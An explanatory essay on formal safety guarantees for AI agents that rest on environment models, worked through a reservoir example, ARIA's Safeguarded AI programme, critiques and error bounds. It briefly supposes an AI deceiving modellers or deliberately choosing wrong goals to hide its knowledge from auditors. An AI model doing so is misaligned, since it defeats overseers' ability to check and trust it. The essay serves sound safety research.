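# How much a formal safety guarantee for an AI agent is worth when it rests on an environment model

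## What a safety proof about an agent says and what it assumes

A formal safety guarantee for an AI agent is a mathematical proof that the agent will keep some kind of harm rare, or prevent it altogether, in an environment described by equations. Engineers have long used such proofs for communication protocols, spacecraft designs and pacemakers. Some AI researchers now want one before a powerful AI system is allowed to act. How much protection a proof gives depends on how well the equations match the agent's real surroundings.

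An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it knows. The environment model, which many AI papers call a world model, is a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to those actions. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, or how probable unacceptable ones may be. The verifier is a program that works out whether the policy meets the specification in the model. It produces a certificate, which is a proof or bound that other people can check.

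Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the paper that named this family of proposals, put the pieces together as follows. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a model, for instance the probability of harm. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The number belongs to the pair. The same policy in a different model has a different number, so every such guarantee has a conditional form:

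> If the environment model holds, the probability of harm is at most p.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the system to satisfy the specification only "with respect to the world model". They also require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The verifier cannot check that requirement, because its only access to the world is through the model.

A safety proof that doesn't use an environment model supports a weaker claim. A proof about a dam's control program alone can show that the program never commands a gate to open past its limit, but not that the water stays below the top of the dam, because that depends on the rain.

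### Computing the probability of harm

The usual model for this work is a Markov decision process, which resembles a board game with all its rules written out. It has a set of states (the positions on the board), a set of actions available in each state, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next.

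*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the calculation with a children's game. Players roll a die to pick fruit, and they lose if a raven reaches the orchard before the trees are bare. In a small version, one apple and two cherries are left and the raven is two steps away. The die's four equally likely faces show an apple, a cherry, a raven and a basket, which lets the player choose either fruit. Picking the apple leads to a position with a winning chance of 20/27, picking a cherry to one with 19/24, and the raven's step to one with 13/36. A good player therefore uses the basket to take a cherry. The winning chance is the average of 20/27, 19/24, 19/24 and 13/36, which is 145/216, or about 0.67. The chances for the later positions come from the same calculation, carried back from the end of the game, where the chance is 0 or 1.

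Safety verification runs the same calculation with "reach a harmful state" in place of "win". Write x(s, k) for the probability of reaching harm from state s within k steps. Then x(s, k) equals 1 if s is already harmful, and x(s, 0) equals 0 for every other state. For the rest,

x(s, k) = the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s′ given s and the chosen action) × x(s′, k − 1).

If the verifier knows the agent's policy, it uses the action that policy picks in each state; otherwise, it can assume the worst action in every state. A bound proved under that assumption covers every policy the agent could follow, including one that nobody can interpret, but it is often too pessimistic to be useful. The method scales well beyond board games. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a survey of the field's applications, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose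 models had more than ten billion states.

### The reservoir

Suppose an AI agent sets a reservoir's gates once an hour, or 8,760 times a year. The harm to avoid is overtopping, which is when water runs over the top of the dam and can wash it away. The agent comes with a certificate that the chance of overtopping within a year is at most one in a million.

In the model behind the certificate, a state records the stored volume (in small increments), the gate positions, the recent inflow and the time of year. One line of bookkeeping moves the state forward each hour:

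storage next hour = storage now + inflow − release.

The inflow is random, with probabilities that hydrologists fitted to past records. The release depends on the gate setting and lies between the outflow with every gate shut and the outflow with every gate open. The verifier assigns probability 1 to all states with water above the crest, works backwards through 8,760 hours, and calculates that the probability of reaching such a state from the starting state is 0.000001 or less. Spread evenly, that limit allows a chance of about one in 8.8 billion per hour.

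The example is simplified but realistic. *Learning-based hierarchical control of water reservoir systems* (2020) models the Hoa Binh reservoir in Vietnam, which holds about 6 billion cubic metres and helps to protect Hanoi from floods, as a Markov decision process with the same ingredients. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also lists water operations among the possible applications of a research programme of the British funding agency ARIA.

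The proof for the reservoir rests on four premises that it does nothing to establish:

- **Inflow statistics.** The river behaves like the fitted distribution, including in storms larger than any on record and in the way wet hours follow one another.
- **Gate response.** The gates reach the commanded position within the hour, also at night, in a storm, with debris in the water.
- **Sensor accuracy.** The level that the agent reads is the level of the lake.
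- **No other causes.** Only inflow and release change the water level. A landslide into the lake or the collapse of a dam upstream has probability zero, because the model has no state for it.

The assumption that sensor readings match the true water level has failed at a real reservoir. On December 14, 2005, operators were pumping water into the Upper Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri. According to the *2005 Upper Taum Sauk Dam Failure Case History*, malfunctioning and badly programmed or placed sensors failed to indicate that it was full, and the last pump ran until water had been flowing over the top for six or seven minutes. The embankment collapsed, and the flood, which peaked at an estimated 8,184 cubic metres per second, injured five people in a state park. Even a controller with a correct safety proof would have done no better on those readings if its model equated the reading with the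 water level.

Designers can move some of this inside the model. They can give each gate a probability of jamming, or let the policy depend on a noisy gauge reading instead of the true level. The second change turns the model into a partially observable Markov decision process. Volk and colleagues note that verifying these is undecidable in general, and that tools therefore search for upper and lower bounds. Both changes improve the model, but they also add premises, because someone has to supply the jamming probability and the size of the gauge's error.

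### Three ways to doubt the certificate

Somebody who distrusts the one-in-a-million figure may have any of three questions in mind, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Whether the proof is valid is a mathematical question that a computer can largely settle. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. Checking needs more care when the verifier calculates a probability numerically. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision setting of their model checker, Storm, from its default of one in a million to 0.1, the computed chance of winning the full orchard game fell from 0.6314 to 0.5815. An absolute error of one in a million would not matter in a board game, but it would be as large as the reservoir's entire bound.

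*Is the specification right?* The specification has to capture what people want. If it requires only that water never overtop the dam, an agent can satisfy it by opening every gate at the first sign of rain and flooding the town below. This could happen even with a valid proof and a perfect model.

Only observation of the river, the gates and the gauges can provide evidence that the model is right. A longer or more carefully checked proof cannot replace it. This question is easy to skip because people tend to quote the number from the proof without saying that it depends on the model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to critics that any strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. That seems correct, since an operator who relied on testing alone would depend on the same assumptions about inflows and gauges, possibly without ever having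 listed them. But listing an assumption does not make it more likely to hold, and the list may omit the most important one.

### Two meanings of "verification"

The model question is harder to discuss because two communities legitimately use the word "verification" for different activities, and neither activity compares a model with the world.

In computer science, formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification relative to a model. In computational science, where people simulate airflow, climate or the stresses in a bridge, verification means checking that the simulation code solves its equations correctly. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) divides this checking into code verification and solution verification. Code verification tests whether the program implements the intended algorithms, for example by running it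 on problems with a known exact answer. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result. Together, the two can be called "numerical verification".

For the reservoir, formal verification would show that, in the model, the gate policy keeps the probability of overtopping below one in a million. Numerical verification would show that the program that simulates water moving down the valley solves the flow equations accurately. Both could succeed even if the model did not match the real river.

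The National Research Council defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". The intended use matters because a model can predict one quantity well and another badly. The Council's example is average stress and maximum stress in a component. A reservoir model that predicts the monthly average level to within a few centimetres may be excellent for planning irrigation. But the certificate depends on the highest level in the worst hour of the year, and accuracy on the monthly average is weak evidence that the model predicts that level well.

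Software engineers use "verification" and "validation" in another way. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), which reproduces an explanation written for a NASA software facility, gives the standard distinction, in which validation checks whether we are building the right system and verification checks whether we are building the system right. Validation in this sense is about the customer's needs, so it is closer to the question about the specification than to the one about the model. William Oberkampf, a simulation specialist, acknowledges in *Verification & Validation* (2021), a discussion hosted by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, that the terms "mean different things in different settings". A phrase like "verified model" can therefore mislead. A simulation engineer will take it to mean that the code solves its equations, while a member of the public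 may well take it to mean that the model is true.

The two activities can also work together. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe biologists who use model checking to study poorly understood cell processes. The biologists write down a hypothesis as a model, compute what follows from it, and compare the result with laboratory measurements. In a study of a growth-factor signalling pathway, experiments later confirmed the computed predictions. This use of model checking tests the model, whereas a safety certificate takes the model as a premise and leaves it untested unless somebody arranges a separate test.

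### Parameter error and structural error

A model can be wrong in two broad ways. It has a parameter error if its form is right but its numbers are wrong, and a structural error if it lacks a variable, an interaction or a kind of event that matters. The reservoir model has a parameter error if the hydrologists have set the chance of a very wet hour at half its true value, and a structural error if it cannot represent a jammed gate. The National Research Council uses "structural error" more widely, for any discrepancy between a model and the true system, so the term needs some care when used across fields.

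The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More data of the same kind will usually reduce a parameter error. Another thirty years of inflow records would give a much better estimate of the chance of a wet hour, but they would contain nothing about gates. Some errors can be classed as either kind. If the climate is getting wetter, one modeller will say the old inflow figures are wrong, and another will say the model leaves out a variable for the trend.

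An error in a model's probabilities can matter more than a structural error. In the full orchard game the best player wins with probability 0.6314. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each die face vary from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the best achievable winning chance ranged from 0.4315 to 0.7961, a bigger effect than the player's strategy had. They also tried a game with an extra character who steals some fruit before play begins. Leaving the thief out of the model is a structural error, but it makes the model only slightly pessimistic, because the true winning chance for a player who can see the trees is 0.6657. Structural error is still troublesome for a safety guarantee because nobody can put a range on a quantity that the model does not contain.

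When an agent plans with its model, either kind of error can lead to a bad decision. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes a robot whose internal state loses track of an obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot may then have too little time to stop. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) lists missing variables, omitted relations and incorrect structure as sources of uncertainty, and concludes that safety claims should stay conditional on their assumptions about the system's dynamics and operating conditions.

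### The effect of cheaper proofs

For most of the history of formal verification, the proof took the most effort. That effort grew steeply with the size of the system, and only specialists could do the work, so few projects got far enough for the quality of the environment model to be the main worry. AI systems that search for proofs have greatly reduced the effort. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to understand and audit. More computing power helps much less with some of those assumptions. An AI system may be able to redo the reservoir proof overnight whenever the policy changes, but the inflow record the proof relies on still grows by only one flood season a year.

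## Where the environment model comes from in current proposals

Hydrologists and engineers could write the reservoir's environment model by hand, because a dam has few moving parts and a long record of inflows. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI are meant for agents with much wider effects, and they differ on who or what should write the model.

### What the definition demands

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that meets three criteria:

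1. The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the model. It may use a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the computation runs longer.
3. The model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If feasible, it should also be conservative, allowing more behaviour than the real surroundings can show.

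The third criterion is the hardest to meet. The word "relevant" limits what the model must include, so a model for a specification about overtopping can ignore the fish in the lake. But it can't ignore landslides, and deciding what is relevant already takes a good understanding of how dams fail. The criterion also covers the agent's influence on people. If the specification limited flood deaths downstream, the model would have to allow for the possibility that residents trust the new controller and build closer to the river.

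Dalrymple and colleagues place the ways of building a model on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Environment model | Who or what writes it | What would show it to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | Nobody | Only the system's behaviour in tests |
| 1 | A black-box simulator | A learning algorithm | Agreement with new observations |
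| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | A learning algorithm | Agreement with new observations, and enough credence for models that scientists have already proposed |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models | People, possibly with machine learning | A full audit by experts in the field, and agreement with new observations |
| 4 | A simplified model with a proof that it follows from physical laws | People or AI systems | The proof, plus measurements of the starting conditions |
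| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody | Nothing, because there is no model to be wrong |

The scale ranks the approaches by how much safety each would give if it succeeded, not by how likely each is to succeed.

At Level 0, developers rely on testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a human intervening. This is evidence of a low failure rate only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test, an assumption nobody had written down. They may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

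Level 5 avoids this problem but is severely limited, because it covers only what the system outputs, as in the proof that a dam's control program never commands a gate past its limit. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single system to mix levels, and suggest Level 5 for sensors and weaker models for people. Sensors are an odd choice, given what happened at Taum Sauk. A proof can cover a sensor's software under all conditions, but it can't show that somebody mounted the sensor at the right height.

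### Models that engineers write

Engineers already write environment models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists do the same for epidemics and particle collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect writing models by hand to give the best understanding of the models' assumptions and of when those assumptions hold. They place such models at Level 4 or 5.

That rating seems too high. The reservoir model is handwritten, but hydrologists fitted its inflow distribution to past records rather than proving it from the laws of physics. By the paper's own descriptions, the model belongs at Level 3, and only if experts have audited all of it.

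Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems without help from machines.

### Programs that language models write

A language model could help by writing the environment model as a probabilistic program, which makes random draws so that each run produces one possible history and many runs together give probabilities. For the reservoir, the program might draw the hour's rainfall, calculate how much of it reaches the lake, and then draw whether each gate jams. A hydrologist could read the program and object that it treats jams as independent of storms when gates jam more often in storms, an objection nobody could raise by inspecting a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues think this approach could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result, and they see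 predictive accuracy as the main difficulty.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of that paper who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, describes a more cautious division of labour in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Narrow AI systems would suggest parts of a model, propose edits and generate surprising consequences of the model to help human experts spot mistakes. Ammann does not want AI to do all of the modelling, because its mistakes, or an attempt to deceive, could then pass straight into the model that is supposed to constrain it. Ammann also wants people to be able to audit the whole model.

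The audit is likely to become the slow part. AI agents may soon write environment models far longer than any team can read closely, and even a reviewer who checks every line still has to notice what the model omits. The landslide in the reservoir example would be missing from either a short program or a long one, but a reader is more likely to notice the omission in the short one.

### Simulators that learn from data

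A learning algorithm can also produce the whole model from observations, without any step that people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in novel situations. For a dam, the novel situation that matters most is a storm larger than any on record. To address this, they prefer to infer a probability distribution over many candidate models, so that the system stays uncertain where data are sparse. Checking that this distribution gives reasonable credence to published scientific models would expose a learner that had missed known science, but it would reveal much less where scientists have no good model.

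Ammann's response to critics cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in a simulation its engineers had fitted to data. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that the approximation has no certified error bound.

The robot's engineers could record as many shots as they liked, and the robot lost only a point when a prediction was wrong. A dam operator has neither advantage. The reservoir's certificate depends on what happens in a flood that nobody has yet observed.

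### Models derived from physics

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed the most ambitious route, which is to start from the best current theories of physics and prove that a simpler model is a "sound abstraction" of them. Roughly, this means that the simpler model allows, in coarser terms, everything the physical laws allow a system to do. A safety proof in the simpler model would then hold wherever those laws hold.

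Dalrymple and colleagues consider current theories completely accurate in some domains, since effects such as quantum gravity make no difference to today's AI systems. The specification would have to require the system to stay inside those domains. They see the amount of computation as the main obstacle. Nobody can simulate a lake atom by atom, so they propose building the model in layers, the way scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules, molecules of atoms, and atoms of elementary particles.

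Even a complete derivation would leave out facts that are not laws. Fluid mechanics can be used to predict how water flows through a gate of known shape, but not whether a log is lying against the gate. Andrew Dickson, in a 2024 essay that Ammann quotes, argues that anyone using such a model would also need detailed and complete data about the starting conditions. Ammann replies that this is true only of models that make exact predictions. A model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving its exact value, and that prediction can be correct while much about the system remains unknown. This answers the demand for complete data, but someone must still justify the limits that go into the model, such as the largest inflow the river can produce.

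The disagreement is sharpest over DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the sequences they make are safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that this requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that the proof would also need quantum chemistry.

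Ammann's response replaces the question with a narrower one, whether a virus can infect a person. Showing that it cannot would require comparing every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, one would model whether the viral protein could help the virus enter the cell, which involves a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. The test would be cautious and would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann says that the wider defence system she builds on this test is beyond current capabilities.

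The narrower question is far more tractable than simulating a human body, but a "yes" to it provides less assurance. A virus that cannot enter a human cell could still destroy a wheat harvest, so the specification has to cover harms such as crop loss too. The guarantee also depends on the model's assumption that those surface proteins are the only way into the cell.

### ARIA's change of course

A funder's choices give some evidence about which of these models are practical today. Ammann recounts that the original early-2024 thesis of ARIA's programme had two aims. One was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The other was to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks an AI's output against a model and a specification before letting it through.

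In November 2025, ARIA moved £18m set aside for fine-tuning machine-learning models into tools for modelling and proof, because AI had progressed faster than the programme expected. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also looked less likely, and the programme turned towards making society more resilient.

The new thesis, published in May 2026, puts cybersecurity first. The letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* invites applications to a £20m ARIA call for AI-enabled formal methods in cybersecurity, which is open until July 1.

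Ammann cites the urgency of the threat and the potential to expand what is possible as reasons for starting with cybersecurity. It also happens to be the field where building the environment model requires the least discovery. One project from the call, Keystone, is building software that serves language models to many users at once, with machine-checked proofs that it works correctly. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a paper on the project, points out that this software has an unusually clean specification, because a language model computes the next piece of text as a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and its input. The project therefore doesn't have to work out that function from observation.

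Formal verification of software is already advancing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The environment of compiled code is largely a processor, and its manufacturer publishes what each instruction is supposed to do, but there is no such specification for a river.

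ARIA still plans to work on physical systems once the tools mature. Ammann's thesis lists energy, transport, telecommunications, industrial processes and medical devices, and outlines two kinds of product. In one, a planning tool makes recommendations with guarantees relative to a formal model, and people decide what to do with them. In the other, an automated controller runs alongside a monitor and a backup controller, and the certificate covers the combined behaviour of all three. ARIA is also funding a common mathematical language that can combine software, continuous physical processes, chance and neural networks in one model. The language is meant to represent uncertainty both when the probabilities are known and when nobody can assign them.

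Ammann suggests that for scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". This is a considerably weaker aim, because even a fully consistent climate model can predict the wrong temperature.

The programme ends at the close of 2027, which leaves little time for the physical work. Ammann lists another application-focused funding call that year as an open question and expects the most important uses to come from other people after the programme ends. Certified dams and power grids may therefore depend on whether anyone else adopts the tools.

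### Whether the proof only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, objects to the approach of combining a model, a specification and a verifier. He thinks a developer who supplies all three still has the safety problem and has "just moved it around a bit", because the developer now has to convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't.

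Dickson made a similar case using NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not make the landing computer's software fail, but no proof about the descent to Mars, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. He argued that proofs about AI systems would likewise concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He also expected AI to help much more with proving than with modelling, which he thought posed the greatest difficulties. Anthropic's 123 libraries are strong evidence that AI can help with proving, but they provide little evidence about whether it can help with modelling a physical system.

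Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. She replies that a useful model has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but need not be exact. A monitor can add protection by switching to a more conservative policy if observations stop matching the model. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, she adds that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down.

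The critics are right that the doubt ends up in the model, but it may be easier to deal with there. Threat modelling for the reservoir would start with much the same list of dangers as the environment model, including jammed gates. A threat modeller might then reasonably judge that the operators would cope with a jam. To build the formal model, somebody has to commit to a probability of a jam. The verifier then works out whether two jams in the same storm would break the one-in-a-million limit, and people are poor at judging combinations like that unaided.

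A further advantage is that developers can reuse the same model and specification for successive AI systems, as Ammann points out. Replacing the reservoir's agent would require a new proof but not a new study of the river. However, an error in a shared model affects every agent that relies on it.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, supported by hardware that people can trust not to have been tampered with. That could work for the agent's software and chips, but it can't show that the gates match the engineers' drawings, so somebody will have to go and inspect the gates.

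Ammann's account of where the approach applies narrows the dispute considerably. She thinks it suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. Dickson would probably agree about chatbots. Physical infrastructure remains in dispute, and people matter there too, since they operate the grid and use its power. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would be a human-level AI. They propose instead that the model allow a set of behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check safety for all of them.

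### Whether a dangerous AI implies an accurate model

Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to the worry that the world is too complex to model. Many of the most alarming scenarios involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. If an AI can do this, they argue, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because causing a disaster takes less knowledge than ruling one out. An AI that wanted to flood the valley would only need to know that opening every gate releases a lot of water, whereas the certificate has to be right about every storm, every fault and every sequence of gate settings the policy might produce. The AI could also choose the plan whose outcome is easiest to predict, and adjust it along the way. Some disasters, such as the overtopping at Taum Sauk, are unplanned and require no accurate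 model.

The premise that a capable agent must predict its surroundings well is better supported. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Jonathan Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have such a model. The paper also shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

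The recovery works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely the lake is to rise in an hour when it starts at a certain level with the gates half open. The auditor tells the agent to create that situation 100 times and to aim for either at most 20 rises or more than 20. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. The auditor then repeats this with other thresholds in place of 20. If the agent switches goals at around 30, its choices imply that the probability of a rise is about 30 percent.

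This suggests that people could extract the model inside a capable agent, but auditing it would be harder. The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. The method produces a table of probabilities, which an auditor can compare with measurements, but unlike a program, the table doesn't show the reasoning behind them. The auditor also learns only about situations they think to ask about, and an agent could hide its knowledge by deliberately choosing the wrong goal.

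Rare events are harder still. If an event has probability p in each attempt, a competent agent will prefer the goal "it never happens" to "it happens at least once" until the number of attempts reaches about 0.69/p. The reservoir's certificate allows about a one in 8.8 billion chance of overtopping per hour. The auditor would have to give the agent goals that span roughly six billion attempts to distinguish a chance that small from zero by this method.

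## How an error in the model changes the guarantee

No river follows a fitted distribution exactly, so the reservoir's real chance of overtopping will differ from the certified one. If engineers can bound the model's error in a single hour, a short calculation gives a bound on the certificate's error over a year. Hourly errors that look negligible can add up to far more than a certified risk of one in a million.

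### The error in a single step

Suppose that in some state the model gives the lake a 50% chance of falling over the next hour, a 30% chance of staying level and a 20% chance of rising. The true chances are 45%, 30% and 25%. Adding the smaller figure for each outcome gives 45 + 30 + 20 = 95%, which is the overlap between the two distributions. The remaining 5% is their total variation distance, which is the largest possible difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For example, the model gives a 50% chance that the lake does not fall, and the true chance is 55%.

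The per-step error, written ε, is the largest total variation distance between the model's and the world's next-state probabilities over all states and actions. Because ε is a maximum, it is large even for a model that is very accurate in ordinary weather but inaccurate in one kind of flood.

### From one step to many

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap between the model's and the world's state distributions at each step. When the same policy runs in both from the same starting state, the probability of being in state s after t steps is P_t(s) in the model and Q_t(s) in the world.

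1. The probability that the two share in state s is the smaller of P_t(s) and Q_t(s). Adding this up over all states gives the total overlap, M_t. At the start M_0 = 1, because both are certainly in the same state.
2. In the next step, the model and the world each spread the shared probability in s over the possible next states. Those two distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε, so at least that fraction of the shared probability remains shared.
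3. Adding up over all states gives M_{t+1} ≥ (1 − ε) × M_t.
4. Repeating this n times gives M_n ≥ (1 − ε)^n.

The third line is an inequality because probability that has separated may come back together by chance, which the argument leaves out.

To apply this to safety, treat harm as permanent, so that a lake that has overtopped counts as "overtopped" from then on. The chance of overtopping within n steps is then the chance of being in that state after step n. The model and the world can disagree about it by at most the part that does not overlap:

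> real probability of harm ≤ certified probability + 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, had already proved the same limit for formal verification and showed that no smaller limit holds for every pair of models. In their example, one model can never reach the harmful state and the other has a chance ε of moving to it in each step, so after n steps the probabilities of harm are 0 and exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

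Dalrymple and colleagues also give the formula in a footnote, as a simple example of how to account for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, and a proof shows that the policy meets the specification in the model, then people should assign a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n to the policy meeting the specification in reality. This is the bound above with a certified harm probability of zero. The overlap also gives "wrong with probability ε" a meaning for a model that predicts only probabilities. One can imagine the model and the world sharing their random draws, so that in each step they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε.

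### The reservoir after a year

If ε is 0.00001, an extraordinarily small error for a model of a river, then (1 − ε)^n is about 0.916 after the year's 8,760 decisions, and the added term is about 8.4%. The certificate's one in a million is too small to change that rounded figure. To keep the added term down to one in a million as well, ε would have to be about 1.1 × 10^-10, or one in 8.8 billion. This equals the hourly allowance for overtopping, because in the worst case all the misplaced probability leads immediately to overtopping.

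The 8.4% is the highest risk the proof allows when only ε is known about the model's error, not an estimate of the risk. The actual error in the computed probability can be much smaller than the bound. Bian and Abate tested their bound on a toy weather model by replacing its continuous humidity with 1,000 levels, with an ε of 0.001. The simplified model gave a probability of 0.365437 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The exact answer was 0.365845, a difference of about 0.0004, while the bound allowed an error of 0.003.

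A finer calculation can remove some of that slack. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the gap between model and reality as a sum of single-step prediction errors, then bounds each error by its total variation distance. Without that last step, each error counts in proportion to the difference in danger between the predicted and actual states. The verifier has already computed the danger in each state. If the predicted and actual lake levels always have overtopping chances within one in 10,000 of each other, the added term for the year falls to 8,760 × 0.00001 × 0.0001, or about nine in a million. That is far below 8.4%, but still nine times the certified risk. The engineers would also need evidence that no error leads directly to a much more dangerous state.

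The guarantee weakens over time. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* that the bound approaches 1 rapidly as the number of steps grows. With the same ε, the reservoir's added term reaches about 99% after 50 years of hourly decisions. Without a time limit, closeness in each step guarantees nothing about the chance of ever reaching a goal. They give an example of three states that are all within ε of each other, for any ε above zero, but whose chances are 0, 1/2 and 1.

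Issuing a new certificate every day doesn't solve this. Each day's added term would be only 0.024%, but the daily terms add up to the same yearly figure unless somebody corrects the model during the year. The problem is smaller for a task that ends. Spork and colleagues describe a bound equal to ε times the expected number of steps before the process either reaches the goal or can no longer reach it, provided that the same states are dead ends in both systems. If an agent controlled the gates during a single flood that lasted 50 hours on average, and overtopping was impossible afterwards, the added term would be at most 0.05%.

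### Errors that depend on the past

The product formula requires the error to be at most ε in each step, whatever has happened before. If engineers know only that the model is wrong in each step with probability at most ε, averaged over all possible histories, then only the simpler bound nε is guaranteed to hold.

If a maintenance crew takes a gate out of service for one randomly chosen hour in every ten, and the model omits this, the model is wrong in any given hour with probability 0.1. The model is certain to be wrong in at least one of the ten hours, because if the gate has worked normally for nine, the crew must take it out in the tenth. The sum, 10 × 0.1, correctly gives 100%, while the product formula, 1 − 0.9^10, gives 65%.

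For the reservoir with ε = 0.00001, the sum gives 8.8% and the product 8.4%. The two formulas differ noticeably only when nε is large, and by then the guarantee has lost most of its value. Recent work often uses the sum. For example, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the error after H simulated steps by Hε or 1, whichever is smaller.

A single wrong number that stays wrong all year affects the guarantee differently from a new error every hour. Suppose the engineers think there is a one in 100,000 chance that they have misread the drawings of a gate. That part of the model is then either wrong in every hour or right in every hour, so the chance that the misreading affects the year is still one in 100,000. Raising 0.99999 to the power 8,760 would wrongly treat this one doubt as thousands of separate ones. But if the engineers did misread the drawings, the errors can all be in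 the same direction, and the small probability of the mistake doesn't limit the damage.

Suppose the inflow model gives every hour a 50% chance of being wet, and the real chance is either 40% or 60%, with equal probability. If the real chance were redrawn every hour, ten wet hours in a row would have a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, as the model predicts. If it is drawn once and holds all year, the probability is the average of 0.4^10 and 0.6^10, or about 0.3%. The average chance of a wet hour is the same in both cases, but the fixed error makes the long wet spells that threaten a dam about three times as likely. However, a fixed error shows up in the data after enough hours.

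Researchers draw a similar distinction when they plan for the worst error in a given range. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes definitions that Iyengar gave in 2005. In the static model, an imaginary adversary chooses the transition probabilities for each state and action once and has to keep them. In the dynamic model, the adversary may choose again on every visit. The dynamic adversary can do at least as much damage, so a proof against it also covers a fixed error. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) adds that the two worst cases are equally bad over an unlimited horizon if the possible errors in different states and actions are independent and the policy depends only on the current state.

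### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, has a version of the bound called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on how agents should explore. It concerns the value of a policy, which is its expected total reward when a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

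Lobel and Parr write ε_R for the largest error in the predicted reward and ε_T for the largest L1 error in the next-state probabilities. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. The older lemma limits the difference in a policy's value between the model and the world to

> ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²),

and Lobel and Parr prove a smaller limit:

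> 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

With γ = 0.99 and no reward error, the two give:

| L1 transition error | Older bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.04 | 198 | 66 |

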